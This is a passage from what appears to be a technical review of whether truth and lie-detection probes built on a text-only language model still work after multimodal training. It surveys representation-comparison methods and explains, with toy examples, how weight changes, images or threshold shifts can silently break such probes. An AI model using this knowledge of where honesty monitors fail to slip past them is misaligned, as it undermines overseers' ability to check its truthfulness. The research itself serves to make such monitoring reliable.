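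Some developers finish with preference training, which makes the model more likely to give responses that people or a judge model preferred. This can change the language model's weights again, and it may target properties closely related to truth, such as whether a description mentions objects that aren't in the picture. In text-only models, assistant training seems to have changed how sycophantic lies relate to other falsehoods, so preference training on images could plausibly have a similar effect. None of the comparisons below isolates the effect of preference training.

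### Frozen, partly trained and fully trained language models

| Treatment of the language model | Weights that change | Activations on text-only input |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen throughout | None | Identical to the parent's |
| Low-rank update | Small matrices added to the old weights | Different, but identical again with the update switched off |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all | Different |
| Multimodal from the start | All, from random values | No parent to compare with |

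If the language model is frozen during multimodal training, text-only inputs start as the same vectors and pass through the same layers as in the parent model. Every text-only probe score and steering effect is therefore the same, provided that the prompt format and numerical precision are also the same. Experiments are needed only for inputs with images.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected a frozen image encoder, CLIP, to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-2b-it. They trained only a linear map between the two, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instruction examples. Their model answered 39.6% of the questions correctly on GQA, a test about the contents of pictures, while LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 62.0%, which shows why developers usually unfreeze the language model. Some of that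 gap must come from size, since Gemma-2-2b-it is much smaller. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't there, their model was 72.6% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the original LLaVA-7B, even though LLaVA's developers had trained its language model.

Developers can also add new layers that bring in visual information, without changing the existing layers. *Attention Guided Alignment* describes a setup like this, where the language model's own attention layers stay intact. If such a model skips the new layers when there is no image, and its other language weights haven't changed, its activations on text-only input are again the same as the parent model's.

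Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The matrix's output for an input x changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, and BAx always lies in a space of at most eight dimensions. If a truth direction is perpendicular to that space, the update doesn't directly change the probe's score at that point. But later layers are nonlinear and can spread the change into other directions, so a low-rank update doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep working.

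*Multimodal View Training* (2026) applies LoRA to a model that handles speech as well as images. It presents each training text as typed text, synthesised speech and a picture of the printed words, and updates only the LoRA weights. In Qwen3-Omni, one of the models it covers, the encoders and connectors already work with the language model before this training begins, so switching off the update would restore Qwen3-Omni, not a text-only parent. The three forms would make a useful test for truth probes. "Paris is in France" is the same claim whether typed, spoken or printed, so any difference in the probe's score must come from the form of the input.

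Full fine-tuning can change any weight in the language model, so researchers have to test whether a truthfulness direction found beforehand still works. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) examines one such model, LLaVA-Next 7B, whose developers trained Vicuna-7B on visual instructions together with an image encoder.

### Changes in weights and changes in input

An experiment that takes a probe from the parent's text and tests it on the descendant's images changes two things at once. Let P(s) be the parent's activation at the end of a statement s, D(s) the descendant's activation for the same statement, and D(i, s) its activation when an image i comes first. Then

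D(i, s) − P(s) = [D(s) − P(s)] + [D(i, s) − D(s)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on plain text, and the second is the effect of adding the image. A linear probe multiplies activations by fixed weights w, so its score changes by w times the first bracket plus w times the second, and a researcher can measure the two parts separately. In a frozen model, the first bracket is zero. In other models, the second bracket reflects training as well as the input, because training influences how much the text tokens attend to the image.

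The toy probe from earlier, with w = (3, 0) and b = −7.5, shows how an image can change the sign of a score without any change in weights. "Paris is in Japan" had activations (1, 1) and a score of −4.5. Suppose that a layer's attention adds nothing to this vector when there is no picture. With a picture, half the attention goes to visual tokens whose average contribution is (4, 0), so the layer adds (2, 0). The activations become (3, 1) and the score rises to 1.5, the same score "Paris is in France" had without a picture. If the picture is the misprinted map that puts Paris in Japan, the positive score agrees with the map even though the statement is false.

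In most of these models, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, and the image comes first. If the statement came before the image instead, a frozen model would produce exactly the same activations for it as its parent, because the image can't affect tokens that precede it. Putting the statement first is therefore an easy control, although it fails in models whose attention runs both ways across the prompt.

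The effect on a probe also depends on whether the image shifts every statement's activation by the same vector. If it does, only the probe's threshold needs correcting. If it shifts different statements' activations in different directions, the probe's ranking of the statements can also change, and adjusting the threshold won't fix that.

### Concept shift vectors

Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, measured how uniform such movements are. They used LoRA to train separate copies of LLaVA, which contains Vicuna-1.5-7B, to emphasise places, colours or sentiments in image captions.

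To extract concepts, they chose a word such as "bus" and recorded the residual stream for many images whose captions contained it. They used k-means clustering to sort these activations into 20 groups and treated each group's centre as a concept. They interpreted each concept from the images that matched it best and the vocabulary words it would make most probable if the model used it to predict the next word. After training on places, these words newly included "District" and "Crossing" for some of the bus concepts. Other concepts barely changed, and a few had no close counterpart in the new model.

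Khayatan and colleagues then ran the same images through both models. For each image in a concept's group, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged these differences to get the concept's shift vector. They added this vector to the original concept and compared the result with the closest match in the fine-tuned model. Across 14 words, most shifted concepts shared more of their top vocabulary words with the fine-tuned concepts than the unshifted ones did. They plot this overlap separately for each word and each kind of training, and describe the recovery of the fine-tuned concepts as partial.

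The centre of a K-means group is the average of its activations, so the shifted concept is the average of aₘ plus the average of bₘ − aₘ, which equals the average of bₘ. This is the fine-tuned model's average activation for the images that were grouped together in the original model. If training moved every group a long way but kept its members together, recovery would still be perfect. Partial recovery therefore suggests that training regrouped some of the images.

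Their measure of consistency is more useful for predicting what happens to an old probe. For each concept, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the individual shifts and the mean shift. In the copy trained on colours, concepts with more consistent shifts were easier to recover, with a correlation of 0.65. Consistent shifts are also easier for a probe to handle, because if all activations move in nearly the same direction and by similar distances, the probe still ranks them in the same order.

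However, both models in each comparison are multimodal, and both received images. The study measures the effect of specialising LLaVA further, so it can't show how much Vicuna's representations changed when Vicuna was trained to become LLaVA.

### Comparing features before and after

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare a text-only parent with its multimodal descendant in much more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Because it can use only a few features at a time, each one tends to respond to something recognisable, such as one object being above another.

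In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare LLaMA-3.1-8B with LLaVA-More, a multimodal model built from it. They started with existing autoencoders for LLaMA's layers and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 questions about images. Each feature kept its index in the dictionary, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how much the feature changed direction.

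When the autoencoders were trained only on text tokens, their features stayed close to their original directions at every layer. When they were trained on visual tokens, the features turned sharply in the early layers and lined up with the parent's again only in later ones. The autoencoders trained on text also fitted the new activations better, leaving 0.5% of the variation unexplained on average, compared with 3.7% for those trained on visual tokens.

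This is fairly strong evidence that training did not rotate the whole residual stream, which is the kind of change that made the toy probe fail. Such a rotation would have made the old dictionary a poor starting point for text too, and the dictionary's directions would have had to rotate at every layer.

Naghashyar and colleagues also report that multimodal training adapted about 5% of the features, but this figure is a poor measure of how much the model changed. To count as adapted, a feature had to respond to visual inputs and be among the 25% whose directions had turned most. A quarter of the features would meet the second condition even if none had turned far. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), largely the same researchers applied the rule to two more models and found that about 20% of features had adapted in PaliGemma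 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B.

For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, an angle of about 28 degrees. Part of that angle could be noise. Batra and colleagues trained the autoencoders for eight layers twice, changing only the random seed and data order, and the two versions of a feature had an average cosine of 0.93, or about 22 degrees. The spatial features they studied most closely were more consistent, at 0.98.

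They also searched the parent model's entire dictionary for the best match to each of PaliGemma 2's features. They classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as new, and found none that had moved to another place in the dictionary. The preserved share may be too high, because the new dictionary began as a copy of the old one, and a feature that never activates during the extra training gets essentially no signal to change, even if the model itself has changed. Nearly half of the features didn't respond to the visual questions. Some of the rotation may also be due to the text tokens in this data coming after images, rather than to new weights.

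A direction can also stay the same while its influence changes. Batra and colleagues tested this by deleting individual features from PaliGemma 2's activations and measuring its accuracy on questions about spatial relations. They compared versions of the model from before and after instruction tuning, both of which could already process images. Across ten features, deleting one lowered accuracy by an average of about 3 points before instruction tuning and 12 points after it. Deleting the feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy by 2 points in the earlier version and 31 in the later one, while deleting the feature for "ahead of" lowered it by 10 points in both.

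The researchers picked these features for their large effects in the later version, which exaggerates the average difference. Even so, the vector for "right side of" was exactly the same in both tests. A truth direction's steering effect could likewise grow or shrink during multimodal training without the direction itself changing.

A small number of attention heads also learn to focus on visual information during instruction tuning, according to *SparseMM* (2025). *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* found that such heads cluster in certain layers, in models from four families with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. If training concentrates its changes in those layers, whether a probe still works after training may depend heavily on which layer it reads.

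None of these studies looked for a truth feature. A truth direction might not match any single dictionary feature, and if it combines many features, the small share that rotated could include important ones.

### Effects on text-only reasoning

Two studies suggest that training on images changes how models process text even when the prompt contains no image. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's average text representation and its average visual one, and scaled it to a unit vector v. While the model solved text-only problems, they removed this direction from its activations by replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v.

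In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on navigation questions, such as whether a series of steps leads back to the start, but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing other directions that carried as much of the activations' energy didn't cause this selective damage, so deleting a large part of the signal doesn't by itself explain the effect.

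It's harder to show that multimodal training created this dependence. Zhang and colleagues removed the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, and accuracy on the task fell by only 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 in Chameleon. They conclude that training on images largely introduced the effect. But Chameleon's developers trained it on text and images from the start rather than building it from LLaMA-7B, so there's no reason to expect the two models to share the same axes. LLaMA-7B could have an equivalent direction elsewhere that this test would miss.

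The Qwen models allow a better comparison because Qwen3-VL has a text-only parent. The text models already showed the effect, with the intervention damaging spatial tasks by between 18.5 and about 34 points more than symbolic ones. Training on images seems to have strengthened an existing structure. This fits the autoencoder results, in which most of the parent's features survived and some became more influential.

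The layer where removal did the most damage also varied widely. It was layer 5 in Chameleon-7B, layers 3 to 8 in three of the Qwen models, and layer 27 in Liquid, a language model later trained on images. A truth probe at layer 15 would therefore come after the most affected layer in some models and before it in others.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) studies binding, the way a model keeps track of which property belongs to which object. Given "the cup is red and the plate is blue", a model can match the first object to the first colour (positional binding) or link "cup" to "red" through what the words represent (symbolic binding). The study found that pretrained language models relied more on symbolic binding and less on positional binding after they were turned into vision-language models. In its smaller training experiments, the exact strategy depended on the image encoder and sometimes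 varied between random starting points. Two vision-language models built from the same language model could therefore bind differently, and a probe that works on one might fail on the other.

### Where image and text representations meet

Venhoff and colleagues traced visual tokens through their frozen model, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations. At each layer, they measured how well the text features could reconstruct the visual tokens and how many features this took. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the descriptions of the most active features matched something in the picture. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens didn't fit the model's language features well, so a probe applied directly to them would receive unfamiliar input.

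Truth probes usually read the last text token instead, so it matters when information about the picture reaches the text. Rajaram and colleagues investigated this in LLaVA-Next 7B by setting all the visual tokens to zero at a chosen layer. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 of 32 it had a negligible effect on their coherence. They concluded that the visual information had reached the text tokens by then. Coherence is a weak measure of this, because a fluent description of the wrong object could still score well. But adding vectors to the visual tokens also had less effect in deeper layers, which is consistent with their conclusion.

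If both findings hold in the same model, visual tokens become language-like mostly after the text tokens have stopped drawing information from them. This could explain why steering vectors that Rajaram and colleagues derived from text worked no better on visual tokens than random vectors. It also suggests that a probe on the last text token should be placed after the transfer of visual information to the text, since an earlier probe may miss information from the image.

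Whether images and text share features by then depends on how one measures sharing. Rajaram and colleagues asked people to describe what activated a feature in text and in images, and counted the feature as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of multimodal features was higher in deeper layers, but overall they found the image and text representations quite separate.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared 1,000 images with their captions in LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, and in the intermediate layers an image's activations were more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. Sounds and their labels showed the same pattern in SALMONN, a model that takes audio. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures. In some intermediate layers, the correct colour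 was the closest word in the whole vocabulary for more than 20% of the visual tokens. This is far above chance, but most of the tokens were still closer to some other word.

The two studies are compatible because Wu and colleagues used a relative measure. An image with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to other captions passes their test, even though it is far from all the captions. Images and text could therefore form two distant clusters with similar internal arrangements. A truth probe might then rank claims about images correctly, but with a threshold set on text, it would label nearly all of them true or nearly all of them false.

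## Neuroscience tools for comparing two representations

Neuroscientists can't compare two brains neuron by neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) point out in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that different individuals have different numbers of neurons, so no complete one-to-one matching can exist. A pattern of brain activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. Two brains therefore have no axes in common, and a direction in one brain's space can't be interpreted in the other's without a map between them.

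Each entry of a multimodal model's activation vector still has a counterpart in the parent language model, whereas models trained from different random weights have no such correspondence. Most of neuroscience's tools were designed to compare representations without this correspondence, and some are insensitive to changes that would break a truth probe trained on the parent.

### Representational similarity analysis

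One solution is to compare the relations among activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposes this as a general framework for relating brains, computer models and different measuring instruments. The basic method has three steps:

1. Present the same n stimuli to both brains and record the pattern of activity for each, x₁ to xₙ in one brain and y₁ to yₙ in the other.
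2. Within each brain, compute how dissimilar every pair of patterns is. A common measure is Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ), where r is the Pearson correlation across neurons. The results fill an n × n table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
3. Correlate the two tables over the n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs of stimuli.

Step 2 removes individual neurons from the comparison, so the two brains can have different numbers of them. This allowed Kriegeskorte and colleagues to compare monkeys with people. They had electrode recordings from 674 neurons in two monkeys, and they scanned four people with functional MRI (fMRI). fMRI tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Both species saw the same 92 pictures of objects, and the recordings came from inferior temporal cortex, a region that represents objects.

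Across the 4,186 pairs formed by the 92 pictures, the two species' dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.49. In both species, the patterns fell into animate and inanimate clusters, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate ones. Pairs that share a picture aren't independent, so the researchers tested significance by shuffling the picture labels 10,000 times and recomputing the correlation each time. No shuffle produced a correlation as high as 0.49 (p < 0.0001).

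The overall figure hides a lot of variation. The correlation was 0.66 among pictures of humans, 0.20 among inanimate objects and −0.05 among human faces, though the last figure is uncertain because there were only 12 faces. A parent model and its descendant could likewise agree well overall but poorly on the few kinds of statement that a probe has to judge.

The more basic limitation is that distances don't depend on direction. In the toy model whose two activations traded places, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" are 2 units apart before the swap and 2 units apart after it. The other five distances between the four statements don't change either. Representational similarity analysis with these distances gives a perfect score of 1, while the old probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. (The measure 1 − r does change under some rotations, because it subtracts each pattern's average across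 neurons, but it ignores any reshuffling of the neurons.)

This is not a problem for the original purpose. The distances between points determine their arrangement up to rotation, reflection and shift, so they determine how well the best linear probe could separate two classes, but they contain no information about how well one particular probe will do.

### Hyperalignment and Procrustes rotation

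To reuse a probe on another brain, researchers need an explicit map between the two brains' activity patterns. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, built such maps from the responses of 21 people who watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. Everyone saw the same thing at each moment of the film, so the researchers could pair activity patterns across people without labelling what was on the screen.

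Their method, hyperalignment, rests on the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings one set of points closest to another. For paired activations xᵢ from a parent and yᵢ from a descendant, it means finding the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Ryᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of M = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢᵀ. Subtracting each set's average beforehand keeps a constant shift between the sets from distorting the rotation. The old probe's score for a new activation y is then w·(Ry) + b. This equals (Rᵀw)·y + b, so one can use Rᵀw as the new weights instead of rotating the activations. In the toy example, R swaps the two entries back, and the weights change from (3, 0) to (0, 3). "Paris is in France", now at (1, 3), scores 3×3 − 7.5 = 1.5 again.

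To align data from more than two people, Haxby and colleagues rotated the second person's data onto the first person's, then the third person's onto the average of those two, and so on through the group. They then rotated everyone's data onto the resulting group average and recomputed the average. A final rotation onto this new average gave each person's map.

They tested the maps by classifying one person's activity with a classifier trained only on other people's:

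| Task | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the same person | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which 18-second film segment | 32.0% | 70.6% | Not possible | Under 1% |
| Which of seven kinds of face or object | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 14.3% |
| Which of six animal species | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 16.7% |

For the film segments, they fitted the maps on one half of the film and tested them on the other. For the pictures, they fitted the maps only on the film. The transferred classifiers performed as well as classifiers trained on the same person, but the transferred ones had the advantage of training on several people's data.

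The film's variety mattered. When Haxby and colleagues fitted maps on responses to the still pictures instead, the maps worked for those pictures but didn't generalise to the film. Similarly, a map between a parent model and its descendant fitted on sentences about cities could fail on questions about photographs.

Most researchers also have far fewer sentences for fitting the rotation than the language model has dimensions. Once their average is subtracted, 600 activation vectors span at most 599 dimensions. If each vector has 4,096 entries, the data don't determine the rotation in the remaining 3,497 or more dimensions, so any part of the truth direction that lies there won't carry over reliably.

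As with the swapped entries, a rotation that aligns the two representations is evidence that the arrangement of the statements survived, but the truth direction may still have moved.

### Drifting signals in motor cortex

Even within one brain, electrodes in the cortex record a changing set of neurons from week to week, so the axes of the recorded activity change and a decoder that once predicted an animal's movements gradually stops working. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) asked whether the underlying activity had changed or only the sample of neurons.

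They recorded from six monkeys that repeatedly moved a handle from a center position to one of several targets, usually eight. For each day, they reduced the activity of about a hundred neurons to a few dimensions that captured most of its variation (10 for primary motor cortex). They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction a in one day's data and a direction b in another day's data such that a·x and b·y correlate as strongly as possible, and then repeats this for further pairs.

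In one monkey's primary motor cortex, alignment raised the similarity of activity between days from 0.38 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two blocks of trials from the same day. Across all the motor cortex recordings, which spanned up to two years, aligned activity was nearly as similar across days as within a single day.

Alignment also improved decoding. In an example from premotor cortex, where activity reveals the intended target before the arm moves, a classifier trained and tested on the same day was right 73% of the time. A classifier trained on a different day was right 23% of the time with the recorded activity and 54% with aligned activity, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight targets. Alignment therefore recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy in this example. Gallego and colleagues report that, across all pairs of days, aligned classifiers did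 almost as well as same-day ones.

*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* later applied the same kind of alignment across different monkeys. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* applied it to recordings from two people, spanning 1,106 and 871 days.

Canonical correlation can stretch and shear a space as well as rotate it, and Gallego and colleagues discuss whether this flexibility might make unstable activity look stable. As a control, they applied a nonlinear transformation to the real activity that kept the clusters for each target. Alignment became markedly worse, so the method can't make every pair of recordings match. But they acknowledge that it would hide a genuine linear change in the activity.

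The risk of overfitting is greater with language models. If there are fewer sentences than dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can usually match the parent's and the descendant's activations perfectly even if they are unrelated. A good match is therefore evidence of a relationship only on sentences that weren't used to fit the map.

Stable behaviour also does not imply stable activations. Gallego and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which artificial networks learned to reproduce a monkey's muscle activity accurately, but the networks' internal activity resembled the monkey's only when the researchers added constraints during training. A descendant could likewise answer text questions exactly as its parent did while representing the answers differently.

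### Centered kernel alignment and related scores

Researchers who compare neural networks often use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019. It resembles representational similarity analysis but starts from dot products instead of dissimilarities. First subtract the average activation from each model's vectors. Then compute Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ for every pair of statements in one model and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ in the other. The score is

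CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

It equals 1 when the two tables are proportional. Rotating either model's space leaves the dot products unchanged, so CKA ignores rotation completely.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh et al. (2024) prefer a score that uses only each item's nearest neighbours. For every item, they find the k closest items in each model and compute the fraction that the two lists share. They applied this score to language models given Wikipedia captions and vision models given the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods resembled those of the vision models.

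Most of these models had never been trained together, so text and image representations already resemble each other somewhat before any multimodal training. A high similarity score between a descendant's image and text activations is therefore weak evidence about what that training did. The score before multimodal training is a better baseline than zero.

Zero is a poor baseline for CKA because even unrelated matrices can have high CKA if they are wide enough, as shown in earlier work that Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy discuss in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. For two sets of independent random vectors with d entries each, CKA over N statements is about d/(d + N), which is about 0.80 for 1,000 statements and 4,096 entries. This happens because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so both similarity tables have large entries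 on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and the diagonals match.

Bangachev and colleagues caution that real activations are far from random, so the formula doesn't give the size of the effect in practice. An unbiased version of CKA corrects for the effect. A simple check is to shuffle the order of the statements for one model and see how far the score falls.

Model stitching, which Huh and colleagues also review, tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers run the first layers of one network, pass the result through a small trained map, and feed it to the later layers of the other. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the earlier ones' output. Stitching is closer to steering than any similarity score is, because both depend on what later layers do with the representation. Huh and colleagues note that LLaVA is an example of stitching,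 with the connector as the map. But the trained map can compensate for a change of axes, so stitching doesn't show that an old steering vector would work without such a map.

### High scores with broken probes, and the reverse

Three invented cases show how badly an overall score can mislead someone who wants to reuse a probe. In each case, the averages for true and false statements are 3 units apart along the parent model's truth direction, and individual statements vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. The CKA values are for a dataset with many more statements than dimensions, which avoids the problem with random vectors.

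| What training does | CKA | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates the whole space, turning the truth direction by 90 degrees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.983 |
| Erases truth but keeps a topic direction with a variance of 100 | Over 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the truth direction but scrambles 999 others | 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The first case is a larger version of the swap. In the second, the loss barely changes CKA because each direction contributes roughly the square of its variance. Topic contributes 100², or 10,000, and truth only about 11. Real models may be similar. In the datasets of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, true and false statements are thoroughly mixed along the directions in which Llama-3.3-70B's activations vary most, so the truth directions must be among those with less variance.

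In the third case, the old probe works as well as before because its weights on the scrambled directions are all zero, even though the score suggests that almost nothing survived. A real probe would have some weight on those directions and would perform somewhat worse. Still, a low score is no reason to discard a probe without testing it.

### Cross-decoding

Cross-decoding tests whether a decoder trained in one condition, such as looking at pictures, works in another, such as reading, without refitting. Within one person's brain, the axes are the same in both conditions, so this corresponds to transferring a truthfulness direction from text to images within one model without changing it.

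Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*. Six people each saw more than 8,000 stimuli in a scanner, a mix of photographs of everyday scenes and short captions. For each person, the researchers trained linear decoders that use brain activity to predict the features an artificial network computes for the same scene. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the features of the correct scene than to those of an incorrect one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

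| Decoder trained on | Tested on photographs | Tested on captions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | About 88% | 68.0% |
| Captions | 73.3% | About 72% |

Nikolaus and colleagues report the two cross-decoding scores. The two approximate figures are calculated from each decoder's average over both kinds of test, which was 78.2% for the photograph decoder and 72.5% for the caption decoder.

Both cross-decoding scores are well above chance, so the brain must represent some of the content of a scene in a similar way whether a person sees it or reads about it. Transfer from captions to photographs lost more than transfer in the other direction. When tested on photographs, the decoder trained on captions achieved about 61% of the gain over chance achieved by the native decoder, which was trained on photographs. The figure for the other direction was about 83%. The raw score was still higher for transfer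 from captions to photographs, but photographs were much easier to decode in general, so the comparison with native decoders is needed to see which transfer lost more.

The researchers also trained decoders on both kinds of stimulus together, and these averaged 81.9%. They were as good on photographs as decoders trained only on photographs, and better on captions than decoders trained only on captions. Training on both text and images could help truth probes too, but success wouldn't prove that the two share a truth direction, since a joint probe can be the sum of a text probe and an image probe.

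Nikolaus and colleagues guarded against this when they searched for brain regions with shared representations. They required the joint decoder to work on both photographs and captions, and each of the two specialised decoders to work on the kind of stimulus it hadn't been trained on. A study of truth probes could apply the same four tests.

When a decoder fails in the new condition, cross-decoding alone doesn't show whether the information is missing or has only moved.

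### The cost of a rotation or a shift

Researchers can start with the most direct test of a descendant model by running the parent's probe on it unchanged. This test has no equivalent for two different brains, but it is sometimes possible within one brain if the instrument measures the same tissue each time. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* reports decoders of intended movement direction that still performed above chance without retraining after more than 100 days in one monkey and more than 900 in another. Above-chance performance is a low bar, but the result shows that drifting axes are partly a measurement problem.

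If the old probe does worse than a native one, we can use a simple model to estimate how much of the loss a rotation could explain. Assume that the mean representations of true and false statements are 3 units apart, that representations are normally distributed around each mean with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and that the probe's weight vector has length 1. If θ is the angle between the probe and the descendant's truth direction, the probe's mean scores for true and false statements are d = 3 cos θ apart, and the standard deviation of the scores within each group is still 1.

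The difference between a random true statement's score and a random false one's has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, since the two variances add. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Angle | Separation d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.967 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |

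Small and moderate turns lower the AUROC only slightly because the cosine falls slowly at first. Tsatsos measured turns of up to 35 degrees after text-only training, and a 35-degree turn would lower the AUROC by about 0.024 in this model. Beyond 90 degrees the ranking begins to reverse, and at 120 degrees the AUROC is 0.144.

A shift in the activations can lower a probe's accuracy without changing its AUROC. A probe at 0 degrees, with its threshold halfway between the two averages and 1.5 units from each, classifies Φ(1.5), or 93%, of statements correctly. If multimodal training, or the presence of an image, moves every activation 1.5 units towards "true", the ranking stays the same and AUROC remains 0.983. But the average false statement now lies exactly on the threshold, so the probe misclassifies half of the false statements. It still classifies 99.9% of the true ones correctly, so with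 equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy falls to 75%.

One repair is to subtract the descendant's average activation instead of the parent's, which requires no labels. This works if the new data contain the same proportion of true statements as the old. If 90% of the new statements are true, the overall average lies close to the average true statement, and a threshold there would reject 38% of the true statements. Accuracy would be 66%, compared with 95% if the shifted threshold were left uncorrected. Even a few dozen labelled examples may be safer for setting the threshold than an average over many unlabelled ones.

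### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The table of angles holds only if activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't. In the table, a 30-degree turn gives an AUROC of 0.967. If the probe makes the same turn towards a direction in which the standard deviation is 10, its AUROC falls to about 0.64, because it now picks up a lot of irrelevant variation. If the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, AUROC stays at 0.983.

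Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account. For two probes with weights a and b, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

This version of the cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data, whereas the ordinary cosine compares their weights. The two measures are equal when variation in the data is equal and uncorrelated across directions.

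Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes give the second entry opposite signs, but it varies so little that their scores are almost the same. For example, an activation of (10, 1) scores 11 with the first probe and 9 with the second.

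Two probes can also have a high ordinary cosine but a low Mahalanobis cosine. Weights of (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.20, because the second probe's small weight on the first entry accounts for most of the variation in its scores.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested both measures on probes for different types of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. For each pair of datasets, it compared the similarity of the two probes with the AUROC that one achieved on the other's data. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, both when a probe transferred well, as when one trained on definitional truth was tested on empirical truth (AUROC 0.99), and when it transferred poorly, as when one trained on sycophantic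 lies was tested on definitional truth (AUROC 0.60).

The researchers attribute this to the activations varying along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Weights on the thousands of other dimensions are largely noise, which pulls the ordinary cosine towards zero but hardly affects the scores. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis version's R² was at least 0.957, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.012 to 0.553.

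This is strong evidence for comparing probes within one model. Extending the method to compare a parent with a descendant is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. For that comparison, the covariance should come from the descendant's activations on the inputs of interest, because the old probe will have to score those. The value could be high on plain text but low on questions about images.

The measure also depends on having an accurate native probe. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, suppose the first entry represents topic and the second represents truth. Both probes' scores then depend almost entirely on topic. The scores have a correlation of 0.98, even though one probe ranks true statements slightly above false ones and the other ranks them slightly below. Agreement with a poor native probe may therefore show only that both probes have learned the same irrelevant feature.

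Like any correlation, the Mahalanobis cosine is unaffected by adding a constant to all the scores, so it can't reveal a misplaced threshold. Anyone who can train the native probe already has the labelled examples to test the old one directly. The measure is therefore most useful for explaining a test result. If the old probe fails despite a high ordinary cosine with the native probe, a low Mahalanobis cosine indicates that a small difference in direction has added a large amount of irrelevant variation to the old probe's scores.

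## Probes reused after text-only training or on another model

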